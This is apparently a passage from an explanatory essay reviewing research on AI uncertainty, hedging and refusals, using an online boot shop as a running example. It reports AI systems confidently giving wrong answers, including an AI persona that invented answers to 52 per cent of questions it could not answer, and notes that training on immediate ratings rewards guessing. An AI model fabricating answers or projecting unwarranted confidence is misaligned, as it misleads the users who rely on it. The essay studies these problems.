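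Every question in both collections has a known answer, so the tests show whether a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge. The request for "your widest boot" has a different gap, because nobody recorded the width. Terven and colleagues mention a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, whose questions with missing information and false premises are closer to this request, as are the unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

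Comparing results from different tests is difficult because "error rate" can mean several things. When Kalai and colleagues tested models without stating how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini's errors made up 21 per cent of all questions, 57 per cent of the answers it gave, and 25 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For o4-mini, the same three rates were 77, 79 and 97 per cent. GPT-5-mini looks cautious by the third rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. But a customer who reads only the answers she receives would care most about the second rate, which shows that more than half of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong.

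All these language-model tests use factual questions rather than requests for recommendations. Unlike the answer to a factual question, the right boot depends on the customer. When Wu and colleagues tested confidence signals on recommendations, most did little better than guessing for Llama, a small model that ranked items from a list. Stronger assistants might do better, but knowing when to abstain on trivia questions isn't evidence that a system will know when to abstain from recommending a product.

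A shop could train its own selector on records of which recommended boots customers kept and which they returned as too narrow. The labels would arrive weeks late, and only for boots that customers bought. Once the selector started withholding recommendations, the shop would get no results for the rejected boots and couldn't tell whether the selector was right to reject them. The shop could check by having staff measure a random sample of those boots.

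## How people respond when a system says it is unsure

An accurate warning helps a customer only if she notices it, understands it and acts on it. If boots can't be returned, a tentative recommendation can be worse than none when too many customers ignore the warning. Researchers have tested how people react to such warnings since at least 2003, and one kind of warning made people check less.

### Dice, gauges and stars

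In *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems* (2003), McNee, Lam and colleagues put dice beside recommendations on the film site MovieLens when the film had only a handful of ratings. One die meant low risk and two meant high risk. Participants chose a film to watch in three scenarios, each with a different attitude to risk. According to a summary by Shani and colleagues, people avoided films with dice when the scenario called for caution and looked for them when it called for adventure. In the neutral scenario, they asked for more information about the risky films but avoided choosing them.

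The same icon helped people make different choices in different circumstances, which is encouraging for graded answers. A filter that removed the risky films would have suited only the cautious scenario.

McNee and colleagues found that novices were less likely than experienced users to notice, understand and use the dice display, though novices are the most likely to need a warning.

A little training helped people use the dice, and trained users thought the display was more valuable and the recommendations more accurate. But experienced users who were trained became much less satisfied with the recommender. The display alone didn't change people's attitude to MovieLens, so the training was probably responsible. Perhaps these users learned that some recommendations they had trusted for years were based on very few ratings.

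Shani and colleagues later tested 11 displays of a system's confidence on 32 engineering students. The simplest was an arrow that was either green and pointing up or red and pointing down. The most detailed was a table with a probability for every possible star rating. Each student saw song recommendations with the displays and said whether the system was confident and how confident it was.

The arrow and a fuel gauge were the easiest to understand. The hardest was a row of five stars shaded to show the range where the rating might lie, probably because it looked like an ordinary star rating. A shop that already shows star ratings should therefore use a different symbol for confidence. Explanations significantly improved understanding of only three displays, including the shaded stars.

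Understanding a confidence display doesn't guarantee better judgements. In a second experiment, Shani and colleagues had 160 people, most of them students, judge whether films were relevant to another film and whether lists of tags suited a photograph. Some recommendations showed confidence as bars, a fuel gauge or shaded stars, and others didn't show it. The researchers set the confidence levels themselves, giving relevant items high confidence and irrelevant ones lower confidence in nine queries out of ten, so anyone who followed the display would usually have been right.

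Even so, the displays didn't significantly improve people's judgements, and they slowed people down. Participants who correctly recognised a relevant list of tags took more than 30 seconds with any of the displays and less than 25 without one.

In the remaining tenth of the queries, the display showed high confidence in an irrelevant item. People then called the item relevant more often and said "don't know" less often by almost the same amount, so the display seems mainly to have swayed those who were unsure. People who saw displays from the start were misled more often than those who first judged half their items without any.

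At the end, 22 per cent of participants said the displays had helped them and 36 per cent said they had helped somewhat, although the displays had made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

False predictions can also distort the data a recommender learns from. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues found that people's ratings shifted towards the predictions on their screens. If a shop wrongly shows high confidence in a boot, some buyers may rate it more generously, and the shop's records will then seem to confirm its mistake.

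Shani and colleagues suspect that confidence displays are more useful for choices such as hotels, which people can't judge until they have paid and arrived. Boots of unknown width are similar. But customers who can't judge the fit are also the most likely to believe a confidence display that is wrong.

### Doubt in words

Language models usually express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to this by having 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and more of their final answers were right. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to participants following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed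 some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

Whether it helps to tell people that an answer is uncertain depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the warning leads 20 people in every 100 to look elsewhere instead of accepting the answer, and 60 per cent of them find the right one. If the system is right half the time, 12 of those 20 end up with the right answer, compared with 10 without the warning. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, 12 still do, compared with 18 without the warning.

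How strongly a system hedges also affects how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, and this table shows a few of them.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
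| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which is consistent with about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained that way. People relied on the system less when it said "I'm pretty sure" than when it said the neutral "I would answer", so a designer who uses "I'm pretty sure" to reassure people may make them less confident in the answer.

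If only 4 per cent of people rely on an answer, giving it has almost the same effect as giving none. By the earlier calculation, returnable boots with a 40 per cent chance of fitting are worth recommending, but most customers may disregard the recommendation if the assistant writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's the Fellside".

Expressing uncertainty in numbers may reduce trust less than expressing it in words. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers recognised the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of that fall, while numerical ranges had little effect. The experiments mostly used single facts from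 official or news sources, which readers may trust more than a shop's AI assistant.

Readers also infer confidence from things unrelated to the evidence, such as the length of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. If a model gives its answer a 60 per cent chance of being right and readers give it 85 per cent, the gap is 25 points. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well the model and its readers can tell right answers from wrong ones.

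People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. An assistant that added two sentences about the Fellside's lining and laces could therefore make a customer more confident that it would fit, without adding any evidence about its width.

Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, and both gaps narrowed. In its account of the research, UC Irvine (2025) presents such explanations as a way to help people gauge uncertainty and separate fact from fiction. The method works only if the model's confidence is informative, which is often doubtful for recommendations.

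*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This suggests that a shop should show the customer the product record, where she can see that it has no entry for width.

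### Percentages, coloured words and diagrams

Some claims in a long answer may be well supported and others not. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half the answers were right. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding yes or no.

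One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a bar with a percentage showing how uncertain the whole answer was. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Right answers |
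|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many answers people got right. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6 per cent with shading, 82.7 without) and when it was wrong (57.3 per cent with shading, 51.7 without). The two increases were about the same size, and the extra correct answers and extra mistakes cancelled out.

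One possible reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is, so a model can give a very high probability to every word in a familiar but false sentence. Readers may then take the lack of shading as a sign that the sentence is true.

The diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it clicked fewer links than the group with no uncertainty display (an estimated rate of 0.32 compared with 0.56) and searched the web less (0.25 compared with 0.34). They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. But the percentages in it came from the same model that wrote the answer, so studying them does not replace an independent check.

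A note about width would defeat its purpose if it discouraged phone calls to the shop in the same way. It might do better than the diagram because it tells the customer which fact to check and how, but the experiment didn't test anything like it.

Villavicencio and colleagues did not try to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted realistic estimates, which they note are often overconfident. Their results therefore show how people respond to typical estimates from a small model, and more accurate estimates might have helped.

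### When the system gives no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with right and wrong answers. They showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants clicked a button to reveal each response, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

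One group received nine right answers, nine wrong answers and no refusals. Two groups received two refusals each and two groups received four, with the remaining answers again split evenly between right and wrong. In every refusal, the AI said it was unable to answer the question. For one of the two groups at each refusal rate, it also gave a short reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

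In every group that received refusals, people were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. The table shows average satisfaction with refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | 2 refusals in 18 | 4 refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Short reason | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Giving people a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When refusals were more frequent, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people read.

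In the group without refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38, even though half the answers were wrong. Across all groups, right answers scored about 0.75 higher than wrong ones, which puts wrong answers at roughly 3.0, well above the best-rated refusals.

Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated wrong answers as less accurate than right ones. But participants rated each answer before learning whether it was true. Their accuracy ratings averaged 3.50, with a gap of about 0.82 between right and wrong answers, so a typical wrong answer scored about 3.1, close to the middle of the scale. Most people probably thought it might be true. The experiment shows that they preferred a doubtful answer to none, which is a weaker result than if they had preferred one they knew to be false. They also had nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer.

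Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a system earns more trust for the answers it does give by sometimes refusing. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate and no more confident than answers from the system that never refused. Their judgment was right in this experiment, because the researchers assigned the refusals without regard to which answers were likely to be wrong, so half the remaining answers were false in every group. A recommender that withheld its worst suggestions would leave a better set, and customers might notice that over time, but the experiment couldn't test this.

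Nahar and colleagues also measured how much participants wanted definite answers, using six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People who scored high rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above those that did. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the right ones 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 for people who scored low. The customers who most dislike refusals may therefore be harmed most by confident mistakes.

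A system that answers every question can mislead its users. Nahar and colleagues cite research on an AI persona that invented answers to 52 per cent of the questions it had no basis for answering. Users accepted more than half of these invented answers, so they were misled on more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

People who use a system for work have mixed views about it declining to answer. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews about a research assistant for policy and development that declines to answer when its document collection lacks the evidence. One participant considered "I don't know" half of the answer they wanted, because it marked the limits of the evidence. Another threatened to use Google if the assistant kept saying it. A third compared the assistant to a helpful colleague, who would admit to not knowing and then suggest somewhere else to ask.

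### What pleases people and what helps them

The three outcomes that matter to a designer are trust, satisfaction and the quality of the final decision. A way of expressing uncertainty can improve one without improving the others. A dash in the table marks an outcome without a clear result.

| Form | Trust and reliance | Satisfaction | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars or a gauge beside an item | Unsure people followed the display, even when it was wrong | 58% found the displays at least somewhat helpful | No significant improvement |
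| Dice beside a film | People avoided or sought risk to suit the task | Unchanged by the dice, but much lower among experienced users after training | — |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | Less confidence and less agreement | — | More right answers |
| Percentage for the whole answer | Agreement unchanged | Mostly positive comments | No significant change |
| Shading on doubtful words | More agreement | Divided comments | No significant change |
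| Diagram of arguments | Fewer outside checks | Mostly positive comments | No significant change |
| Refusal with a short reason | No extra trust in other answers | Higher than for a bare refusal if rare, but lower than for a wrong answer | — |

Only the first-person hedge led to better decisions, and it did so by making people trust the system less. Most comments on the diagram were positive, but it reduced the checks that might have caught an error. A company that chooses a display by asking customers which one they like could easily pick one that doesn't help them.

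The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments used different questions, participants and systems. None tested a side-by-side comparison of two options with the evidence for each, or a warning that names a missing fact, such as a boot's width. The reasons in Nahar and colleagues' experiment come closest to naming a missing fact, but "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" could follow any question and gives the reader nothing to check.

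### Satisfaction and repeat custom

Companies have a commercial reason not to let their assistants admit doubt. If customers prefer confident answers, they could switch to a competitor whose assistant gives them. The satisfaction scores for refusals support that worry, as does the participant who would switch to Google. Nahar and colleagues also found that people tended to be more satisfied when they thought the AI was more confident.

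After all 18 questions, participants rated the AI on 13 statements about qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, including whether they intended to use it again. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the five groups. The two explained refusals lowered average satisfaction across the 18 responses by 0.16 points. That is almost exactly the drop expected from replacing two average answers with two responses that scored 1.91, so dissatisfaction with the refusals didn't spread to the other answers.

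Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result, in which people rated a system that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as one that made every prediction. They also cite evidence that people don't necessarily react badly when human advisers admit uncertainty, and that advisers whose confidence varies between predictions can seem more expert.

The moment at which a company asks for a rating may decide the result. Customers who rate an assistant as soon as it replies don't yet know whether the boots fit. Suppose they rated it after trying them on, and gave 4 for a pair that fits and 1 for a pair that pinches. For a pair with a probability *p* of fitting, the average rating would be

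4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

The recommendation's average is higher than the 1.91 for a rare refusal with a reason only if *p*, the chance of a fit, is above about 0.30. At 10 per cent, the recommendation would average 1.3, and the refusal would please customers more. A company that collects ratings only when the answer is given, or trains its model on those ratings, will miss this and reward guesses.

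People's intention to use a system again is also weak evidence that they will. Nahar and colleagues' participants had no rival system to use instead, and the typical session lasted less than 17 minutes. None of these experiments followed customers for months to see who came back.

Evidence on how trust recovers after a mistake is just as thin. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tolerate a system's errors more after a run of successes. Shani and colleagues expect people to come to dislike a recommender that often shows unwarranted confidence, but they didn't test this. If both are right, an early mistake does more damage than a late one, and a system should be most careful with new customers.

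The commercial objection is therefore well supported for single answers but unproven for customer loyalty. It is stronger for companies, such as lenders, whose customers can't easily tell when they have received bad advice.

### From the laboratory to the shop

The experiments probably overestimate how many people would notice and understand a warning in everyday use. Participants read what is in front of them because researchers pay or invite them to, whereas shoppers skim. Novices on a film site were less likely to notice dice beside the titles, so many customers will miss a grey line of text under a photograph of boots.

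The results of Nahar and colleagues' experiment may underestimate how much people care, because no participant had to live with a wrong answer. The customer with a wide foot has to wear the boots, so she has more reason to read the warning and pick up the phone. Someone choosing a medicine has even more reason to do so.

The participants weren't typical shoppers either. Most of Shani and colleagues' participants were students. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only people with degrees and experience with language models, and excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. Almost three-quarters of Nahar and colleagues' participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. Less experienced people may be more easily misled by a confident answer, or more put off by a refusal.

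The error rate was also unusually high. Half the answers in both 2026 experiments were wrong, which makes distrust useful. When a recommender is usually right, a prominent warning on every item could make decisions worse, as the calculation for a first-person hedge showed.

None of these studies tested how people respond when a recommender recommends nothing. Nahar and colleagues' refusals and the research assistant's "I don't know" come closest, but both were responses to requests for information. A shopper who asks for boots and gets no recommendation may mind less than someone who is refused an answer to a factual question, because she can still browse the catalogue. But she may mind more, since shops exist to sell things and an empty panel can look like a fault. Shani and colleagues raised that possibility but didn't test it.

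A shop could run such a test itself. When customers ask about something the catalogue doesn't record, it could randomly give them a plain recommendation, a tentative one that names the missing fact, or a phone number and no recommendation. It would record how satisfied people were with the reply, how many ended up with boots that didn't fit, and how many came back within six months.

The last figure, the share of customers who return, is the hardest to measure. The shop would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 33 per cent. It would need only about 90 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 per cent in the share of customers who bought a pair that pinched. This difference in sample size may be one reason why researchers know much more about what people think of an uncertain answer than about whether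 they return to the system that gave it.
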